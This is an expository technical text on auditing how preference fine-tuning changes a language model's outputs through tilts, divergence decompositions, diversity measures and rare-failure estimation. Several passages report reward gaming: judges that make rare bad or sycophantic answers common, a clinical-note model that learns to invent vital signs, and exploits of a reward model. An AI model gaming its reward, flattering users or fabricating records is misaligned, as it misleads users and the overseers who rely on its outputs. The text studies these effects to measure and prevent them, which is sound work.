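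When responses to the same prompt agree on every feature, a tilt preserves their relative frequencies. The example could not test this because each combination of features belonged to a single response. In practice, too many responses to count contain a list and no warning, and tuning may have greatly changed their relative frequencies.

This can greatly change the explained share. Suppose the four rows of the table stand for groups of real texts, and the token-level divergences add up to 6 nats. The shift between groups is still 0.318 nats. The other 5.68 nats come from changes within groups, which an auditor working only from feature counts would miss. The two features then explain 3 per cent of the total instead of 59.

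The check is straightforward with log probabilities, because responses to the same prompt with equal features should have equal log ratios. A wide spread of log ratios among such responses shows that the feature list is incomplete. Reading the responses at both ends of the spread is a good way to look for the missing features.

Guo and colleagues ran a version of this check in their hint experiments. The relative odds of the answers that the hint did not suggest stayed roughly constant, and the average residual was below 0.013 nats for each of the three models. However, a test with four answer options is much easier than one with free text.

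The check is harder to pass when the base and tuned models write full solutions. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The base model solved 70 per cent of the problems when forced to begin with its most likely first token, and 55 per cent when forced to begin with its twentieth most likely. On a problem with those two success rates, even the strongest tilt towards correct answers would change the relative odds of the two openings by a factor of only 1.27. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on one opening. A reward for correctness cannot explain this concentration, but the comparison covers all of post-training, so supervised examples may have caused much of it.

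A residual also has to be large enough to rule out chance. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (Balsubramani, 2024) presents Ludwig Boltzmann's calculation that the probability of n samples from one distribution showing the frequencies of another falls roughly as exp(−n × KL). With the residual of 0.132 nats and 100 responses, this probability is about 2 in a million, so the two-feature tilt is very unlikely to have produced the tuned model's responses.

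To test the fit formally, the auditor can multiply the residual by 2n, where n is the number of responses, and compare the result with a chi-square distribution. Four groups and two features leave one degree of freedom, for which the usual 5 per cent threshold is 3.84. With 100 responses the result is 26.4, so the auditor would reject the fit. Ten responses would give only 2.6, which is too small to reject it.

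### Where the fit can mislead

**Each prompt has its own constant.** The log ratio of a tilt is λ·φ − log Z(x), and Z(x) differs between prompts. Suppose the base model refuses one request 10 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and tuning multiplies the odds of refusal by e on both, so λ = 1. The refusal rates become 23 and 96 per cent. If the auditor pools the two prompts, the overall rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which gives an estimate of λ of only 0.39.

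Moment matching avoids this error if the weights add up to one within each prompt. The auditor can avoid it in the classifier by pairing one tuned and one base response to the same prompt and predicting which is which from the difference in their features. The constant then cancels, as it does in DPO.

**The base sample may be too small.** The effective sample size gives some warning of this, but the number of responses also limits the estimate directly. When an auditor reweights N base responses, the explained part is the divergence of the weights from equal weights, which cannot exceed log N. With 10,000 responses to a prompt, that limit is 9.2 nats. If the total is 50 nats, the estimated share can't exceed about 18 per cent, even if the features explain everything. A low share may therefore be due to a small sample rather than the choice of features.

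**Choosing features after seeing the responses makes the fit look better than it is.** Adding a feature never raises the residual on the same data, even if the feature is meaningless. The usual remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and report the explained share on another. Kempf and colleagues did something similar. They used a language model to propose differences between two models from 1,000 real user prompts, then tested each proposal on 500 others.

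Each proposed difference was scored on how often it appeared and how reliably it identified the right model. One test model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The proposed difference that it gave harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the prompts. The model's average response had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. An auditor who kept only the features with the largest shifts would report the shorter responses and might omit the harmful advice.

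Held-out data can also show that a fit generalizes. Guo and colleagues used models' responses to hints from two sources to predict how they would respond to a hint from a third, such as a professor. For one model, the average prediction error was 0.015 nats, compared with 0.057 nats when assuming that a given source has the same effect on every question.

**The auditor may not have log probabilities.** Many commercial models return only text, so the auditor has to infer the total divergence from samples, which is very hard. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no reliable lower bound on a KL divergence can exceed roughly the logarithm of the sample size, unless it relies on assumptions about the distributions. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the result for when samples from both distributions are available.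 With 10,000 responses from each model, an auditor can establish a divergence of at most about 9 nats. Establishing 50 nats would take around 5 × 10^21 responses.

Feature rates still give useful lower bounds on the divergence. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through the public interface and found that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. If we treat the older version as the base, that change alone implies an average divergence of at least 0.29 nats.

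**The base model itself may be unavailable.** A substitute checkpoint distorts the fitted multipliers, just as it distorts a reward recovered from log ratios.

Some changes go undetected even with full access because the prompts rarely elicit them. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and neither of their two main methods found the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to express it, and even on those it rarely did.

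## Splitting the shift into mean, spread and tail

An auditor often cares most about one score, such as a toxicity rating or the reward, and wants to know how fine-tuning changed its distribution. The mean may have moved, the spread may have grown or shrunk, and extreme scores may have become more common than those two changes would predict. Fitting three tilts in sequence assigns each change a share of the divergence.

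### Three fits in sequence

The first fit, p₁, is the tilt of the base model that matches the tuned model's average score. The second, p₂, also matches the average squared score, and therefore the variance. The third, p₃, also matches the share of responses that score above a threshold, which the auditor should choose before looking at the tuned model. Because each fit keeps the earlier constraints, the parts add up:

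KL(q||a) = KL(p₁||a) + KL(p₂||p₁) + KL(p₃||p₂) + KL(q||p₃)

The first three terms are the *mean*, *spread* and *tail components*, and the last is the residual.

The sum follows from the Pythagorean relation, which Dymetman proves for any starting point in a family of tilts, not only the base model. The first fit belongs to the same family as the second, with a multiplier of zero on the squared score. Since p₂ matches the tuned model's average score and average squared score, KL(q||p₁) equals KL(q||p₂) + KL(p₂||p₁). The same argument extends the sum to the third fit.

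The auditor fits a tilt to one feature, then two, then three, and records how far each fit diverges from the base model. Each component is the increase in divergence from adding a feature. If the score is the training reward and training reached the ideal tilt, the mean component equals the whole divergence and the other components are zero.

The residual covers any other change in the score's distribution. It also includes changes in the relative odds of responses with equal scores, which can be much larger.

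### A worked example

Suppose the base model's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting by the score with λ = 1 raises the mean to 1 without changing the standard deviation or the normal shape. The divergence from the base model is 0.5 nats, and the share of responses scoring above 3 rises from 0.00135 to 0.0228.

Extreme scores have become 17 times as common, although the variance is the same. The higher average explains all of this increase, but an auditor who saw only the increase might suspect that training had specifically encouraged extreme responses. A change in the tail needs its own explanation only if it differs from what the mean tilt predicts.

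Now suppose the tuned model's scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If they are normally distributed, matching the variance adds 0.318 nats, and the predicted share above 3 drops to about 3 in 100,000. If the auditor instead finds that 1 response in 1,000 scores above 3, raising the predicted share to match adds at least 0.0025 nats, or about 0.0026 if the mean and variance stay fixed.

| Distribution of the score | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 3 | Divergence added (nats) |
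|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 0.00135 | – |
| Mean matched | 1 | 1 | 0.0228 | 0.500 |
| Variance also matched | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.318 |
| Share above 3 also matched | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |

Matching the variance as well as the mean changes the multiplier on the score from 1 to 4 and adds a multiplier of −1.5 on the squared score. The fitted log ratio then rises until the score reaches 1.33 and falls at higher scores. A reward that increased in proportion to the score would not produce this pattern.

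### Why rates belong beside nats

The tail component is only 0.3 per cent of the total in this example. Moving the mean of the base distribution by 0.07 standard deviations, a shift hardly anyone would notice, would add the same divergence. But responses above the threshold are 32 times as common as we would predict from the mean and variance. If those responses are dangerous, this may be the most important finding in the audit.

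The divergence is small because it is an average over all responses. When a behaviour is rare, multiplying its rate s by k adds about

s × (k log k − k + 1)

nats. A tenfold increase from 1 in a million therefore adds only 0.000014 nats.

Other average measures have the same weakness. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) compares economic forecasts by their expected misclassification rate, which is the average probability that an observer who knows both distributions assigns to the wrong one after seeing a single draw. The rate is 50 per cent when the distributions are identical, and correcting the tail in the worked example lowers it only to about 49.98 per cent.

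An auditor should therefore report rate ratios alongside the figures in nats, and say what each ratio compares. In the example, the tuned model's rate of 1 in 1,000 is 32 times the rate predicted from the mean and variance, a twenty-third of the rate predicted from the mean alone, and 0.74 times the base model's rate. The first ratio shows that the fit to the mean and variance underestimates the tail, and the last shows that users will see fewer extreme responses than with the base model.

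### A change in spread without a spread component

Tilting a normal distribution by its own score leaves the variance unchanged, but with most other distributions, raising the average this way also changes the spread. In each row below, a mean tilt accounts for the entire change, so the spread component is zero.

| Base distribution of the score | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean component (nats) |
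|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 |
| Yes/no | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Poisson count | 2 → 4 | 1.41 → 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.29 → 0.10 | 1.30 |

Tallman and West work out the Poisson case, in which the tilted distribution is also Poisson, with a higher mean. If the score is the number of exclamation marks in a response, raising the average from 2 to 4 makes responses with ten or more about 175 times as common. That increase is also part of the mean tilt.

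In the last row, λ = 10 and scores cluster near their upper limit. This λ corresponds to β = 0.1 if the score is the reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range of β, so an ideal tilt can greatly narrow the distribution of a bounded reward at ordinary settings. An auditor who compared only standard deviations before and after tuning might wrongly blame the optimiser for the narrowing.

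*Minimum Relative Entropy Distributions With a Large Mean Are Gaussian* (Smerlak, 2016) shows that the distribution closest to a base, among those with a given mean, becomes approximately normal as that mean grows. The base's upper tail has to fall quickly enough, since an exponential distribution stays exponential however strongly it is tilted. Where the result applies, a normal-looking score distribution after tuning is weak evidence about the shape of the base.

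### Precedents in forecasting

No published audit of a language model seems to use exactly this three-part split. It is built from standard results on moment constraints, and its closest precedents are in weather and economic forecasting.

Kleeman, Majda and Timofeyev (2002), in *Quantifying predictability in a model with statistical features of the atmosphere*, measured how far a forecast diverges from the long-run climate. For normal distributions, they split the relative entropy into a *signal*, due to the difference in means, and a *dispersion* term, due to the difference in variances. With a single score, the formulas are

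signal = (μ_q − μ_a)² / (2σ_a²)

dispersion = ½ [log(σ_a²/σ_q²) + σ_q²/σ_a² − 1]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation under each distribution. In the worked example, these give 0.5 and 0.318 nats, the same as the mean and spread components.

The researchers ran a simplified model of the atmosphere from 100 starting conditions, with 500 simulations for each. Forecasters had traditionally judged how informative a forecast was by its spread, but differences in the mean term, called the signal, accounted for most of the variation in how informative forecasts were, especially for large-scale patterns. The signal was not necessarily larger than the spread term, called the dispersion, whose size depended partly on how precisely the researchers assumed the starting conditions were known. Similarly, in preference fine-tuning, the mean term could be larger on average while the spread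 term explains why the shift is greater for some prompts than for others.

Cai, Kleeman and Majda (2002), in *A Mathematical Framework for Quantifying Predictability Through Relative Entropy*, later extended the split beyond normal distributions, with rigorous lower bounds on the information in a forecast. *Information theory and predictability for low frequency variability* measures what a forecaster loses by keeping only the mean and variance of a set of simulations. That loss corresponds to everything left after the second fit.

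*Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) is the closest economic precedent. It compares professional forecasts of UK growth and inflation with forecasts from statistical models, and uses entropic tilting to test whether the professionals' judgements about the mean, variance and skew make the model forecasts more accurate. Judgements about the central forecast tended to help at short horizons, but some judgements did not improve accuracy. The study separates the same kinds of change as the three-part split, but assesses them by their effect on accuracy instead of their contribution to divergence. For an auditor, this means that a large component is not necessarily beneficial.

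Adrian and colleagues provide a precedent for the tail component. Central banks often describe an alternative economic scenario with only a central forecast and perhaps a few percentiles. Adrian and colleagues fill in the rest of the distribution by tilting the bank's main forecast until it matches those figures, which can include percentiles far into the tail. They studied US Federal Reserve forecasts from December 2007 and December 2018 and found that neither set of scenarios included a severe downturn.

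The most similar study of language models is *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026). It compares repeated estimates of a distribution and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence separately for the most likely outcomes and for the rest. The two results do not add up to the total, because the probabilities within each region are rescaled to sum to one. Rescaling also magnifies small differences among rare outcomes, so the tail figure is usually larger than the total. This is the opposite of the problem with nats, and it makes sampling noise in the tail look important.

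### Order and scale

The size of each component depends on the order of the fits. In the worked example, if the auditor matches the average squared score first, that step accounts for only 0.013 nats, and the mean then adds 0.805. If the share above 3 comes first, it accounts for 0.00005 nats instead of 0.0026, because the tuned model's share is close to the base model's.

Some orders don't give a valid split. Suppose the auditor first narrows the base distribution to a standard deviation of 0.5 while keeping its mean at 0, and then moves the mean to 1. The two steps have divergences of 0.318 and 2 nats, which sum to 2.318, but the true total is 0.818. They don't add up to the total because the intermediate distribution has an average square of 0.25, while the tuned model's is 1.25. The divergences are guaranteed to add up only when each fit matches moments of the tuned model and keeps all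 the moments matched earlier.

Starting with the mean makes sense when the score is the reward, because KL-penalised training should produce a mean tilt and the later components then measure departures from that prediction. For a score that played no part in training, the order is more a matter of convention.

Changing the scale of a score can matter even more. Measuring response length in hundreds of words instead of words has no effect, but taking its logarithm does. Suppose the logarithm of length is normally distributed, and tuning raises its mean by one standard deviation. On the logarithmic scale, this is a pure mean shift with a relative entropy of 0.5 nats.

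If the auditor uses the number of words instead, and length has no limit, no tilt matches the higher average. Any positive multiplier weights very long responses so heavily that the normalising constant is infinite. A model could reach the target average with divergence as close to zero as desired by very rarely producing an extremely long response, so the mean component is zero. A cap on length restores a solution, but the result then depends on the cap.

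### When the second fit fails

Matching the variance can fail in the same way even when the mean can be matched. Suppose the base score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and tuning raises the mean to 2. The mean tilt has a variance of 4. If the tuned model's variance is 3, the second fit exists. If it is 5, the fit would need a positive multiplier on the squared score, and the normalising constant would again be infinite.

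A finite sample can hide the problem. The fitting software may still find weights that match the target, but it will put much of the weight on the few largest scores in the sample, so a new sample could change the fit considerably. A falling effective sample size is a useful warning that the weight is becoming concentrated on a few scores.

Tallman and West point out that constraints on quantiles always have a solution, provided the base model gives some probability to every interval. An auditor could therefore replace the mean and variance with the shares of responses in fixed ranges. In the worked example, without the extra responses above 3, the total is 0.818 nats. Matching the share above the base median accounts for 0.585 nats, and matching the shares in all four quarters of the base distribution adds 0.152. The four shares therefore capture 90 per cent of the change in the score, leaving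 0.081 nats.

Even when a fit exists, it can have a strange shape. In *A robust approach to tilting*, Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf lowered the mean of a slightly asymmetric, fat-tailed forecast from 2.4 to 1.7, and the tilted distribution had two peaks, which made little economic sense. The same change to a normal distribution shifted it without altering its shape. An auditor should plot each intermediate fit before describing its component as an ordinary rise or fall in the score.

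Montes-Galdón and colleagues avoid the second peak by fitting a flexible curve with a single peak. But their method minimises the divergence with the original distribution as the first argument, while the training objective has it as the second. Their curve is also not a tilt of the base, so the Pythagorean relation no longer applies and the components need not sum to the total.

### Different prompts, different shifts

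Pooling responses from several prompts can create a spread component even when tuning doesn't change the spread on any individual prompt. Suppose the base scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each of two equally common prompts. Tuning leaves the scores on the first prompt unchanged and raises the mean on the second to 2 without changing its variance. The pooled tuned scores then have mean 1 and variance 2. Fitting normal distributions to the pooled base and tuned scores gives a mean component of 0.5 nats and a spread component of 0.153 nats.

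The actual mean components are 0 and 2 nats, which average 1 nat. Neither prompt has a spread component. The auditor can also separate the shift common to both prompts from the differences between them. A single multiplier for both prompts gives each a mean of 1 and accounts for 0.5 nats of the 1-nat average, and giving each prompt its own multiplier accounts for the other 0.5 nats.

Pooling can also make the spread appear to shrink. If two prompts have base means of −1 and 1 and tuning raises both to 1, the pooled variance falls from 2 to 1 because the difference between the prompts has disappeared. Users may well notice that change, but the variance within each prompt is the same as before.

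### Diversity before and after preference tuning

Studies of output diversity usually measure the spread of whole responses. A common method converts each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the cosine distance between pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the embeddings have length one, the expected distance between two independent responses equals the total variance of the embeddings, which is one minus the squared length of their average. A mean tilt that moves the average embedding further from zero therefore reduces this measure of diversity, even if the shift has no spread component.

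Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used this measure in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to compare 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. They drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks. The Think models learned from long reasoning traces, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mixture of examples. Reinforcement learning produced the RL-Zero models directly from the pretrained model. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

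| Models | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came before preference tuning. But relative to the supervised model, which is the usual reference for the KL penalty, DPO removed about 37 per cent of the remaining diversity in the Instruct models and 11 per cent in the Think models. The effect was smaller in the Think models, probably because they had little diversity left to lose. The comparison is confounded, since the preference data also differed and the Instruct line started from the supervised Think model.

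Different measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. On creative writing, the semantic diversity of the Think models fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The final models' stories were more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. A language-model judge still preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

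In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found a similar problem with token entropy. They trained small models to find paths through graphs and counted the kinds of route in 64 attempts. A model that learned from its own correct answers used fewer kinds of route than one trained with GRPO, but token entropy did not reveal the difference. An auditor interested in strategies therefore has to define a feature that identifies them.

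Some loss of diversity is desirable because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers. On an instruction-following test, 83 per cent of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct responses. On a set of Python problems, the figure was 38 per cent. An exact tilt towards correctness cannot explain narrowing among correct responses. However, these figures include the effect of supervised tuning, which need not follow that tilt.

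The sampling settings also affect the size of the fall. Every model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the pretrained model's recommended setting is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison consistent, but the lower temperature already concentrates the pretrained model's responses. The measured change may therefore differ from the change users would see at each model's recommended settings.

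Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the diversity of models' outputs with that of target texts. Some models were too uniform and others too varied, and supervised fine-tuning could bring both kinds closer to the target. The paper also cites evidence that annotators favour text to which the base model already assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct responses. A reward that accurately captured this preference would narrow the ideal tilted distribution itself.

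## Checking the tail: rare outputs and heavy-tailed rewards

Responses too rare to affect a score's mean or spread can still determine how a tuned model behaves. Tilting can make a rare error the most common kind of response, and for some rewards the tilted distribution does not exist. Auditors may also need to know the rate of a behaviour that an ordinary test sample probably won't contain.

### How a rare error becomes common

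Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the base model's responses are bad, and the judge that supplies the reward gives them 1 and every other response 0, although the bad ones deserve 0 at most. The judge looks accurate on base samples because it scores 99.9 per cent of them correctly, and an expert who checks 100 samples has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones.

Tilting raises the share of bad responses to 2 per cent at λ = 3, 52 per cent at λ = 7 and 96 per cent at λ = 10. A λ of 7 corresponds to β = 0.14, a stronger penalty than is typical, so bad responses can become the majority at ordinary settings. The covariance rule predicts the increase only if the auditor's base sample contains some of the bad responses.

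Training can also leave rare bad responses in place even when the reward scores them correctly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only when the model produces it. They trained a small model to complete one prompt with two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their method, which trains a second model to find low-reward responses and then makes those responses less likely, reached a much lower probability with almost the same average reward. An auditor comparing only average rewards would have missed the difference.

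### Choosing which responses experts label

Developers can correct a judge with expert labels before training on it, but labels on base samples will usually miss a rare error. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose *envelope sampling*, which selects responses that training might make common. Their guarantee limits the shortfall in penalised true reward, compared with a model tilted by the experts' own scores:

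shortfall ≤ (λ/2) × C × V

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error, measured on the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. C is the largest factor by which any response is more likely under a tilt than under that distribution, where the tilt can use the corrected judge, the experts' scores or any mixture of the two.

In the example, suppose the bad responses deserve a reward of 0 and the judge stays uncorrected. On base samples V is only 0.001, but C is 523, because the tilt raises the share of bad responses from 0.1 to 52.3 per cent. The bound is therefore 1.8 units of reward, and the actual shortfall is 0.42.

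To build the envelope, Dandapanthula and colleagues take the highest probability each response could have after tilting by any reward close to the current judge, then rescale these values to sum to one. No other distribution has a smaller worst-case C. In practice, the developer tunes a model on the current judge, samples from it and keeps its less likely responses more often. The guarantee assumes that the experts' scores and the corrected judge are close to the current judge, which developers usually cannot verify. It also assumes that training reaches the exact tilt.

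One experiment avoids the second assumption by calculating the tilt directly. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time before tilting and 37.7 per cent after tilting by the judge with λ = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the base model left the error rate above 33 per cent, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1 per cent. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

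The other experiment involved training. A four-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, which encouraged the model to invent them. The researchers had another AI model revise the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
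|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

If 1.6 per cent of base samples are such notes, a set of eight has an 88 per cent chance of containing none, which helps explain why the first correction failed. The envelope mainly prevented harm, since quality barely rose above its starting level. An AI model stood in for the expert physicians, so the experiment shows better agreement with a stronger judge, not necessarily better notes.

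### When the reward has a heavy tail

A reward has a *heavy tail* if the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. Z is then infinite for every positive λ, so the tilt does not exist. An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the tilt exists only for λ below 1.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average reward while its divergence from the base is as small as desired. Suppose the share of base responses with a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The average reward is 1.5. A tuned model can raise the share above some high threshold to 10/t and otherwise keep the base model's relative odds:

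| Threshold t | Base share above t | Tuned share above t | Rise in average reward | KL from base (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The reward gain stays about the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The last column shows an alternative penalty, discussed below, that grows instead.

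Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true value plus error. If the true value has a light tail and the KL divergence is vanishing, the average true value cannot rise noticeably above the base model's, so the whole gain in reward comes from the error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result is much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value. The factor exp(λ × reward) then splits into one factor for true value and one for error, so tilting changes the distribution of true value exactly as a perfect reward would. Suppose true value and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. At λ = 1, the average reward rises by 2, of which 1 is true value, and the divergence is 1 nat. A perfect reward would produce the same gain in true value with a divergence of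 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value has no upper limit, its average under the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero.

Whether the reward error is independent of response quality matters as much as how heavy its tail is. The judge in the first example has an error of at most one unit, so the tail is as light as possible, but the error occurs only on bad responses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward errors are probably not independent of quality.

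Their theorem about heavy tails also shows only that such models exist. With a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed reward there is no single optimum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that, under slightly stronger conditions, replacing the tilt with a filter that keeps only responses above a reward threshold still brings average true value back to the base level as the threshold rises.

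### Tails of real reward models

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its reward is technically bounded. The tail still matters in practice if it behaves like a heavy one over the range that training can reach. One warning sign is that the estimate of Z keeps growing as the auditor draws more base responses, because a few new ones dominate the average each time.

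In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. For random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Producing the best example 1 per cent of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, with a relative entropy of 13.35 nats. They therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these reward models.

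Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models still look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to find token sequences that exploit a newer eight-billion-parameter reward model, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. A tail measured before training may therefore not describe the rewards the model receives during training.

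*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tail for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, the paper uses "heavy" in a different sense. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. The tilt always exists for bounded rewards, so this finding doesn't contradict the earlier measurements.

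### Bounded rewards and other divergences

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward of each response, which keeps Z finite. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the benefit from a high average reward makes the problem worse, because the model then does best by getting that average from a tiny share of extreme responses. Limiting rewards also doesn't correct a judge that ranks bad responses above good ones, as the first example shows.

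The other remedy is a penalty that grows faster when a response becomes much more likely. Dey and Juneja (2012) use such a penalty in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, because a minimum relative entropy adjustment may not exist when asset returns have fat tails. Their penalty, polynomial divergence, uses a power of the probability ratio where relative entropy uses its logarithm. Under technical conditions, a solution then exists. They also show that both divergences give the same answer when the constraints only fix the probabilities of separate ranges, so an auditor who matches the shares of responses in fixed score ranges can use either.

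The *chi-squared divergence*, the best-known case for language models, is the average of q/a over the tuned model's responses, minus one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that it suits learned rewards because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy on base responses carries over to the tuned model. After tuning, the average absolute reward error is at most the root-mean-square error on base responses times √(1 + chi-squared). In the first example these factors are 0.032 and 16.6, which gives a limit of 0.52, almost exactly the tilted model's average error.

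With a chi-squared limit, the optimum multiplies each response's base probability by the amount its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold. The weight grows linearly with the reward, so this optimum exists even for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance. Zhang and colleagues derive this result as a special case of one for the wider family of Rényi divergences, where the weight is a power of the excess over the threshold.

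In the first example, with a coefficient of 1/7, the KL penalty lets the bad responses reach 52 per cent, while the chi-squared penalty holds them at 0.45 per cent. However, the chi-squared penalty would hold these responses at 0.45 per cent even if they deserved their high reward.

Hsu and colleagues observed this trade-off when choosing among up to 1,024 responses with an imperfect reward model. Best-of-n and exponential weights eventually selected worse answers as the number of responses grew. Linear weights avoided this but stopped improving early. An intermediate rule, adjusted to each prompt's estimated tail, reached higher true rewards than linear weights and did not decline later. But the tail estimate can be too noisy to use with fewer than about 50 responses.

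Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in training. They raised the rewards to powers of up to 10, keeping their signs, to create heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of the responses rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties they levelled off. But they used the same coefficient for every penalty, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL for the same pair of models, so the stronger penalty may explain some of the benefit.

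Even if a model was trained perfectly with a chi-squared penalty, an auditor who fits an exponential tilt to it will find a residual that looks like a training failure, as with the reversed KL penalty.

### Rates too low to count

If an auditor draws 3,000 responses and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. In general, n responses with no failures give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence. If tuning raises a failure rate fiftyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 responses from the tuned model still has a 22 per cent chance of containing no failures.

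In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to several safety-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

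An automated judge decided which responses were harmful. At this scale, a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. An auditor should therefore read the flagged responses before reporting how often rare harmful responses occur.

The probability of a harmful answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes at about 1 in a million. For one of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases, the chance was 19 per cent. A precise rate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds to similar requests.

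### Reweighting samples from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each failure is weighted by its probability under the audited model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the audited model fails once in 10,000 responses, the proposal fails half the time, and the relative probabilities of different failures are the same under both models. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples fail, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

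Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely. To keep the proposal close to the audited model, they mix the steered model's probabilities with the audited model's, or switch back to the audited model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, including for rates near 1 in 10,000 estimated from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

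The comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 direct samples found no failure, so it cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst failure rate among unseen requests, with good results. However, they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the seen and unseen sets, so most "unseen" requests had paraphrases in the seen set, which made the test easier than one on new topics would be.

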